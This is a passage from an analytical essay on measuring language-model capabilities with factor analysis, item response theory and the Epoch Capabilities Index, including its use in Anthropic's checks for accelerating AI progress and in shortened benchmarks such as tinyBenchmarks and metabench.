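The reasoning factor depends heavily on two models, successive versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.11 and 3.58. The next highest score was 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. The two versions account for more than three quarters of the variance in the scores. The factor may therefore represent a single reasoning ability, or several unrelated improvements that OpenAI made to the same two models.

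The InstructGPT models provide better evidence that language modelling is separate from comprehension and reasoning. OpenAI made them by training GPT-3 models further to follow instructions. In the three smaller sizes, the InstructGPT models scored 3.5, 1.5 and 1.1 units lower on language modelling than their GPT-3 counterparts. Their comprehension scores were higher by at most 0.2, and their reasoning scores hardly differed. Training that acted only through one general factor with positive loadings could not have had these effects. Burnell and colleagues find the drop unsurprising, since instruction tuning moves a model away from the goal of predicting text.

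In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported a much stronger general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They used results for 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested models that anyone can download. The average correlation among their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical studies of people.

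The expected model had four abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, but it gave impossible estimates, including negative variances. A model with a single factor did not fit well either. The accepted model has a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and direct links between three pairs of similar tests, such as European and American history. The general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

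Federiakin (2025), who applies factor analysis to the same leaderboard in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that tests linked in this way share something the factors do not capture, and that the analyst must look at their content to find out what. Here the reason is fairly obvious from the content, as it was with Spearman's Latin and French exercises. But similar content may also have strengthened the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three that cover specialist knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests are narrower than those in a full intelligence battery and that this may have inflated the factor.

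*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

### Intelligence, ability or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", or AGA. They choose "ability" because it is the broader term, and they leave open whether the factor is achievement. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, mistakenly expands the abbreviation as "artificial general achievement" and reports that they decided in favour of achievement.

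Ilić and Gignac avoided the term "intelligence" for two reasons. First, Gignac and Szodorai had earlier argued that current language models may show achievement instead, because they may not meet all the criteria for intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's greatest capacity to complete *novel* standardized tasks, and a language model's training data may include many benchmark questions or close variants of them. Second, general intelligence should also show up in spatial tests, and the 12 tests included none.

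Whether a model acquired an ability through training has little bearing on whether it has a disposition, since someone who learned French at school is still disposed to understand French. But which disposition the model has depends on what it learned. A model that memorized the answers to a benchmark is disposed to answer those questions, but perhaps not any others. A general factor cannot distinguish such a model from one with a broader ability, because a model that memorized the answers to all 12 tests will also score highly.

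### Is the general factor a proxy for size?

Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so differences in size could explain the correlations. Size usually means the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it could account for about 29 per cent of the factor's variance.

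Kearns (2025) goes further and argues, in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which language models had once done worse than the average person. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists, and the lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about liars.

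Kearns fitted five factors to results on 19 tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share, and had the highest loading on 15 of them. Model size accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in this factor. When Kearns predicted each task's results from size alone and correlated the residuals, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

If the factor were nothing but size, the correlations should have fallen to about zero. We can calculate how far they should fall if size is only one of the things behind a general factor. Suppose that every task has the same loading λ, and that size accounts for a share R² of the factor's variance and affects results only through the factor. The correlation between two tasks after controlling for size is then

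λ²(1 − R²) / (1 − λ²R²)

An average correlation of 0.64 means that λ² is 0.64. With Kearns's R² of 0.474, the formula gives 0.48, which is what Kearns found. The agreement is partly luck, because real loadings vary and Kearns used rank correlations. Still, the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is about what we should expect if size explains roughly half of the variance in a general factor.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model, which includes size as an influence on the factors and replaces percentage scores with log-odds adjusted for guessing. The largest factors in this model have shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was "illusory". But Kearns also fitted a version that uses log-odds and leaves size out.

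| Scores used | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor split before Kearns added size, so the change of scale must have caused the split. Log-odds stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range. Going from 50 to 60 per cent correct adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and going from 89 to 99 per cent adds 2.5. A factor whose share falls from 72 to 41 per cent under such a change is a poor basis for claims about how many abilities models have. The split doesn't disprove a general ability either, because all three new factors are related to size and may well be related to one another.

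Adding language model size to the statistical model improved it on two measures of fit that adjust for complexity. This would happen whether the factors were proxies for size or real abilities that grow with size, because size helps predict the results in both cases.

Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted how the strongest fifth of models did on it, using a fit to the other models. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new model's factors and 1.47 with principal components, the method used in "observational scaling laws". The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single task. Prediction from size alone did much worse, with an average error of 3.56, and was less accurate than the factors on all 19 tasks. Results on the other tasks evidently provide a good deal of information about a model beyond its size.

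A factor's correlation with model size is also a poor reason to call it illusory. Thin glasses tend to break more easily than thick ones, but their fragility is still real. Thickness is part of the causal basis of a glass's fragility, and the number of parameters could be part of the causal basis of a language model's abilities. In Kearns's own model, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence results, so controlling for size removes some real differences in capability along with anything spurious. Kearns says that the data are purely observational and do not support causal conclusions, which rules out concluding from them that either size or a general ability is the real cause.

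What remains after controlling for parameter count could still reflect scale in a broader sense, because Kearns did not control for the amount of training. A small model trained for a long time on good data can beat a larger one.

### Removing the trend over time

Newer models are better at most things, so benchmark scores would correlate positively in any table that covers several years. Krakauer examined this using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with scores mostly from developers' own reports. More than half of the table is empty, so his main analysis covers the 19 models that have scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), coding (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first principal component, which he calls the G-factor, accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

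He compares this with the 66 per cent that Ilić and Gignac found, but a principal component normally takes up a larger share of the variance than a factor does. The share also depends on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate at r, the first component takes up

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. With five tests, it takes up 20 per cent even if they have nothing in common. A share of 90 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.87.

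Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71. So models that are better than expected for their date on one benchmark tend to be better than expected on the others. This is good evidence that pooling old and new models does not fully explain the correlations, although the sample was only 19 models.

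Like size, release date can stand in for real differences in capability, since companies release better models later. Large and small models also come out in the same month, and Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, so the correlations that remain after controlling for date could reflect size. Kearns controlled for size but not for date, and none of these studies controls for both.

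The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title comes from separate analyses of four periods, using every benchmark in the main analysis except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to a time when all developers were building larger models and training them on more data, and the fall to specialization, including models trained to reason at length before answering. The last figure is weak evidence, and he calls it only descriptive. To test what chance alone would produce, he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which removed any real relation between the benchmarks. The first component still explained at least 64 per cent of the variance in one shuffle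 out of twenty, and this would happen more often with only four models.

The fall from 92 to 80 per cent comes from comparing eight models with seven, and it may have a simpler explanation, because correlations shrink when the models tested become more alike. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.90 because of one ability. If the spread of that ability among models halves while everything else stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.69. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 while average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent, which left less room for models to differ. The general factor could therefore have weakened even if no developer specialized.

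### Statistical and mechanistic G

According to Krakauer, the first component is closer to a "mechanistic" G if the correlations come from a mechanism that models share, such as the transformer architecture or training to predict text, and closer to a "statistical" G if they come from shared training data or from later models being better. He links this distinction to the dispute between Spearman and Thomson.

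To decide between the two explanations, he subtracted the first component and examined the remaining correlations. He argues that if the same benchmarks stay grouped together in different periods, the pattern reflects how the models compute, and if the groups change, it reflects which models happened to be in the sample. The correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science was stable, at −0.74 in the second period and −0.77 in the third, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. He concludes that a broad division between reasoning and routine execution reflects how the models compute, and that the finer groupings depend on the sample.

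This test is too weak to support the conclusion. Only seven models in each period have complete results on the five benchmarks. Developers also probably trained on much the same text in both periods, which could explain a stable pattern.

The arithmetic produces some of the negative correlations. When the benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, as these do, subtracting the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. The remaining scores must then add up to about zero for every model, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24 for all 19 models. Negative correlations would therefore appear even without the trade-offs between capabilities that Krakauer infers from them. Pairs of benchmarks whose correlations differ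 from −0.25 may still be informative.

If every model in the table is a transformer, the architecture is a constant, like Einstein's intelligence in the example from Borsboom and colleagues, so the correlations must come from something that varies between models, such as their size or the quality of their training. The architecture may explain why such a difference affects many tasks at once, but that is a claim about what would happen if a developer changed a model, and it can't be tested by correlating the scores of finished models.

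### Related models counted as independent

Factor analysis treats each language model as a separate case, but many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others. Anyone can download a model, train it a little further and submit it under a new name. Related models make the effective sample smaller than the number of models listed, and they can also create a factor.

When a leaderboard includes many near-copies of one model, the sign and strength of the correlation between two subjects can depend on which model people chose to copy. Suppose mathematics and law results are uncorrelated among 100 unrelated models, and someone adds 100 near-copies of one model that is two standard deviations above average in both subjects. The correlation across all 200 models is then 0.67. If the copied model were instead two standard deviations above average in mathematics and two below in law,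 the correlation would be −0.67.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and used a clustering method to remove those that were nearly identical. After some further losses, 2,415 remained. They reduced this set to 1,599 by judging names and parameter counts and, separately, to 591 by automatically comparing names among models of the same size. The results were very similar in all three samples, so exact or nearly exact copies probably did not produce their general factor.

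Their filters could not remove all related models, however, because two models with the same parent could both stay in the sample if their names differed enough. A stricter check would keep only one model from each family, or compare correlations computed across families with those computed within each family. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the number of independent cases among the 4,395 is unknown and could be far smaller. The same problem affects the tests of fit, which assume independent cases.

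### Shared training data and shared targets

Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, but differences in their data are more likely to make benchmark scores correlate than the text they share. If one company collects more text than another and filters it better, its models may improve in mathematics, law and coding together, which would produce a general factor in the leaderboard. Krakauer suggests that the overlap could produce correlations without any shared mechanism, but text used to train every model doesn't by itself explain why some models score higher than others.

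Better training data is not obviously a rival explanation to a general ability. It might give a model one skill that it uses in all three subjects, or it might teach the model separate things about each subject, in which case the factor would resemble the total of Thomson's many elements. Developers could find out by retraining a model without most of the legal text and checking which results fall. Burnell and colleagues suggested testing modified versions of existing models as a source of further data, but none of these five studies does so.

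Developers also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind. A company that works hard on the ten benchmarks customers look at will raise all ten scores, so the general factor may partly measure that effort. Controlling for size or release date doesn't rule this out, because two models of the same size and date may come from companies that put different amounts of effort into benchmarks.

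Tests that developers have not prepared for give better evidence. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests, one on completing patterns, one on searching boxes for hidden tokens and one on working out changing rules for sorting cards. Across ten models, the average result on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, so high benchmark results seem to reflect more than preparation for particular benchmarks. But the version of the pattern test that uses images correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Both figures are uncertain because they come from at most ten models, but a test of an unfamiliar kind may well fall outside the general factor, even if that factor looks strong among standard benchmarks.

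### Why the number of factors changes

The studies report anything from one factor to five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Krakauer, main analysis | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that a factor is real. All except Burnell and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in random or shuffled data. Small samples produce large components by chance, so a component must be larger to pass. In Krakauer's main analysis, a second component would have had to explain about 30 per cent of the total variance, compared with about 6 per cent for a sample with as many models as Kearns had. Krakauer's finding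 of one factor and Kearns's finding of five are therefore compatible, because several of Kearns's factors would not pass the test in a sample of 19.

The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of predicting text, on which instruction tuning can worsen performance, and those tests formed a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac included no such tests. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete results, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 62 per cent. An older rule, which keeps every component that explains more variance than a single test, would have given two factors, but parallel analysis gave one.

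The number of factors describes a set of models and tests under a particular rule for counting factors, not how many abilities any one model has. The same language model may score 1.2 on a general factor in one table and have a separate score for reasoning in another.

Measuring how broadly a model succeeds doesn't require factors. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating a model's generality, defined as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, without assuming any underlying intelligence. This avoids the dispute over the number of factors. Federiakin thinks benchmark designers already rely on a similar idea when they treat a very large set of questions as representative of a skill. But someone still has to decide how much each kind of task counts, as with Manley and Wasserman's proposal to measure fragility by counting cases.

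## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every test. This rarely happens in data that cover several years, so Krakauer had to leave about half of his models out of his main analysis. Benchmarks also stop being informative once new models score close to 100 per cent, and old models score close to zero on the benchmarks that replace them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index to try to get around both problems. The index gives every model a single number, even when the models have no test in common. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

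### How the index links different tests

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question and a percentage score in place of the chance of passing.

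Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. This is possible despite the gaps because different benchmarks were run on some of the same models.

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | no score |
| Shared | 27% | 73% |
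| Hard | no score | 27% |

With every slope set to 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty set to 0, the older model's score of 88 per cent on that benchmark puts its capability at 2. Its 27 per cent on the shared benchmark puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. The newer model is 1 unit above the shared benchmark, so its capability is 4. It is 1 unit below the hard benchmark, which has a difficulty of 5. The equation then gives scores for the two tests that nobody ran, about 5 per cent for the older model on the hard benchmark and 98 per cent for the newer model on the easy one.

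The gap of 2 units between the models depends on the slope of the shared benchmark. If that slope were 2, the same scores of 27 and 73 per cent would put the models 1 unit apart. Estimating the slope requires scores on the shared benchmark from other models whose capabilities can be estimated from other tests.

Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's published index instead anchors the scale by setting these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper is roughly 24 points on the index. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to about 125, and a later table from Epoch AI lists it at 126.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The two anchors have no intervals because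 Epoch AI defines their values.

Since the index launched, Epoch has switched to a method that estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value, which gives better-justified error estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The number of benchmarks has grown from 38 in the paper to 41 in Epoch's documentation and about 50 in a 2026 essay on the index. Epoch refits everything together when new results arrive, and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. Voudouris and colleagues object to this population dependence, and the two anchors remove only part of it.

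### What a point means

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says it should capture a broad, underlying capability useful for many tasks. It also says that a value such as 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

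Epoch makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the equation, this means that a ten-point rise always adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, though the amount differs between benchmarks. Ten points would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, and to about 84 per cent on one four times as steep.

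The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that even this limited equality comes from the choice of equation rather than the models. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well while spacing the models differently. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the results determine only the order of the models.

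The logistic curve doesn't settle the spacing either, because one can write the same equation on a different scale. Let S = e^C be a model's strength and T = e^D a benchmark's resistance. Then

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

which gives exactly the same predictions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. On the new scale, their strength grows by a factor of 1.73 every year. An analyst can therefore draw the same progress as a straight line or as exponential growth, and no benchmark result could show that one picture is right and the other wrong.

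The order of the models is much more secure. The essay reports that index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so a different curve would leave the broad picture mostly unchanged. But ranks would be useless for measuring the speed of progress, because a company could make progress look faster by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

The index has no independent unit for benchmark difficulty comparable to the force of a blow for fragility. Ho and colleagues try to supply one by comparing capability with time horizons estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85 per cent of the variance, and at the index's launch a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling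 of the time horizon. This gives the points a concrete meaning for tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software, but only as long as the two measures keep moving together. It doesn't make human working time the right scale for capability in general.

### Is there one ability behind the number?

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, but they use one because it is simple, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81 per cent of the variance on average. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, although it notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly.

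Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines variation in benchmark scores that the single number doesn't capture. It applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, with missing scores estimated from similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is barely larger than one would expect in random data. It gives positive weights to benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics.

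The five models with the highest values on this second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Pure noise would be unlikely to sort the models by company like this. The errors in the main index show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. But the two analyses use much the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

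Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers work on each ability in turn because customers want models that can do everything.

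Suppose that results in mathematics, coding and law each have a loading of 0.8 on a common factor, so that every pair correlates at 0.64. That factor could be an ability of the model, or it could be the amount of money its developer spent on all three subjects. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, because the equation for them is identical. In the second case, though, the latent variable would be a property of the developer. The model would still have dispositions to succeed at mathematics, coding and law, and a high score would still be a sign that most of them were strong. But we could infer little from it about a task on which the developer had spent nothing.

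Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, though one might have expected them to be if both depended on a single ability. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if general ability transferred easily. This is also inconclusive, since training on that data might improve other abilities too.

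Epoch proposes testing models on unusual tasks that have not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the results correlate with the first component, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. The well-known examples may also be atypical, because a benchmark tends to attract attention when the best models do badly on it. Haznitrama and colleagues' image-based pattern test hardly correlated with standard benchmarks, which is weak evidence for the contingent world. Training copies of one model on different skills would be a more direct test.

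### Adding people to the scale

If scores on every benchmark rise with a single capability, whatever the shape of the curve, then whoever does better on one benchmark must do better on all of them, apart from chance and ties. This rule fails badly when people are compared with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on some visual and abstract puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Many models do the reverse, so the puzzles and GPQA rank people and these models in opposite orders.

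In 2026, researchers outside Epoch replaced the single capability with four separate abilities and added nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Their version gives each benchmark a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. It also allows for guessing, so the lowest expected score on a four-option test is 25 per cent instead of zero. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests.

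The best models scored above every human group on the science ability. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but were still behind experts. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. This is strong evidence against a single order of difficulty that holds for both people and models.

It is weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is likely to improve on the one before. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long practical tasks. No frontier model had taken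 the tests that best define the question-answering ability, so the apparent human lead there is only over older models.

The index ranks only AI models, which resemble one another more than they resemble people, so a single order of difficulty is a better approximation for them. Claudiness suggests that this order is still not exact. The approximation could get worse if developers specialise more, or if someone builds a model in a very different way.

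### Looking for acceleration

The main practical use of the index is to track the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI hopes it could give early warning if AI systems began to automate AI research and progress suddenly accelerated. Ho and colleagues look for such an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time and comparing the slopes. On simulated data, they could usually detect a doubling of speed within two or three months. But they also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none, so they recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

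In the real data, the lines met in April 2024. Progress was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares this with a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and connects both with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The essay on the y-axis offers another explanation for the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Adding them may have weighted the index towards the strengths of the new models, so that it rose faster than it would have on a constant mix of tests. METR's figures may not be independent support, because METR also joins a set of short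 tasks to a set of longer ones, and its apparent acceleration comes near the join. The two measures could therefore agree about an acceleration because they share a flaw. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index in its safety assessments. Its policies include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to the automation of AI research, and Anthropic looks for a doubling in the speed of progress. For the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's tests, Anthropic combined Epoch's data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and compared the speed of progress before and after each of the three preceding models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists the results.

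| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Whether progress had doubled therefore depended on where Anthropic put the break. The ratio of 4.28 comes from a single step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the only later model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and found an upward bend, but its size varied considerably.

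Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which staff attributed the identifiable gains to human research. It also argued that any acceleration in the making of Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. Staff reported that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also needs computing power. When it followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than people had thought. None of these arguments relies on the index, which shows at most that progress sped up.

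Later models helped to show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a lasting acceleration. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was 1.0 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.2 to 169.0. This was about as far above the old trend as other recent Mythos models, so Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards once without making it steeper.

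### Does this need a disposition or only a yardstick?

The index doesn't have to measure a disposition to show whether benchmark progress has sped up. In the contingent world, it could rise faster because developers had started to spend more on every subject. That acceleration would be real, and a regulator might want to know about it, even though it came from gains in many separate abilities rather than in one general ability.

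Anthropic's threshold concerns the effect of models on AI research, and a general index may be a poor guide to that. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index but showed a big jump on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. The disposition relevant to substitution is the capability to do AI research, which Anthropic assesses mainly from its experience of using the models in its own work.

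Even an index used only as a yardstick needs a constant scale, and whether it has one again depends on the number of abilities. Suppose the best models gain 20 points a year in coding and 10 in mathematics. An index that weights both equally will rise by 15 points a year. If new benchmarks then raise coding's weight to three quarters, the index will rise by 17.5 points a year, although progress in neither subject has sped up. In the deep world this couldn't happen, because every benchmark would track the same ability and, if the slopes and difficulties were right, the mixture wouldn't matter. In the contingent world, Epoch would have to keep the mixture constant. It couldn't just keep the same tests, because models soon reach the maximum score. It would have to replace each old coding test with a harder one that drew on the same skills, so it would need to know which skills each test requires.

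## Predicting results on tests a model has not taken

Unlike Epoch AI, many users of latent-variable scores don't need to know which skills each test requires, because they only want to predict how a model would do on a test without paying to run it. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of over $10,000 for running one model on HELM. A developer comparing fifty versions of a model would gladly replace 14,000 questions with 100 if the results were nearly the same. The saving is equally large whether the questions draw on a shared ability or the results on them are only correlated, so this use suits the descriptive reading well.

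### Shortened benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted an item response model with several abilities to the published answers of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It describes each question by its difficulty and how much it draws on each ability. They then sorted a benchmark's questions into 100 clusters with similar descriptions and kept the question nearest the centre of each. A new model answers only those 100 questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its cluster.

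The weighted share of correct answers is one estimate of the full score. For another, a computer estimates the model's abilities from its 100 answers and calculates its chance of passing each remaining question. The weighted share is noisy, while the calculated estimate is steadier but goes wrong if the item response model is false. Maia Polo and colleagues average the two. When the questions are a random selection, the weight on the actual answers is

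w = B² / (s²/n + B²)

where n is the number of questions answered, s² is the variance of a single result, and B is the typical error of the item response model's predictions, measured on models left out of the fit. With s² = 0.2 and n = 100, an error of 3 percentage points gives the actual answers a weight of 0.31, and an error of 6 points gives them 0.64. The method therefore relies less on item response theory where the theory predicts badly, and can work even if the theory is only roughly true.

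On MMLU, 100 questions were enough to estimate the full score with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that gets 70 per cent of questions right, an estimate from a simple random sample of 100 would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 330 random questions.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used more than 5,000 models and six benchmarks with 28,632 questions in total. They first dropped questions that nearly every model passed or that had almost no relation to the total score. They then cut each benchmark to 350 questions by trying 10,000 random selections, and fitted item response models to what was left. From these they calculated how informative each question is at each level of ability. In the two-parameter model, with P for the chance of passing, this is

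information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1 for a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty, four times the value of a question with a discrimination of 1. The first question's value drops to 0.07 for a model 2 units more able, which would almost certainly answer it correctly. Kipnis and colleagues divided the range of abilities into bands and kept the most informative question in each, so that the short test would suit both weak and strong models.

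This left 858 questions. A flexible curve fitted to the other models' results converts a new model's answers into predicted scores on the full benchmarks. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.24 points for a single benchmark and 0.58 for the average of all six. The best random selection of the same size had an error of 0.80 on that average, so most of the reduction in questions comes from redundancy in the benchmarks and only some from item response theory. On GSM8K alone, the best random selection was slightly more accurate than the selection made using item response theory.

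Three of the four people who wrote *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and Schulz, later co-wrote the critique of data-driven scores. In 2024 they had found that one factor accounted for 79 per cent of the variability in the six benchmark abilities, and took this as support for "a core set of underlying competencies". Someone can accept the later argument against that interpretation and still use the short test, because the test's error figures don't depend on the interpretation.

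Accurate prediction is poor evidence of how many abilities models have, or of whether the latent variables correspond to anything in them. Kipnis and colleagues fitted one ability per benchmark, while Maia Polo and colleagues allowed up to 15, which Kipnis and colleagues thought far too many to estimate from 395 models. Both methods predicted well. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that a method with no latent variable did better than most. It takes a random sample of questions and uses ordinary regression on other models' results to predict the rest.

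### Tests that adapt to the model

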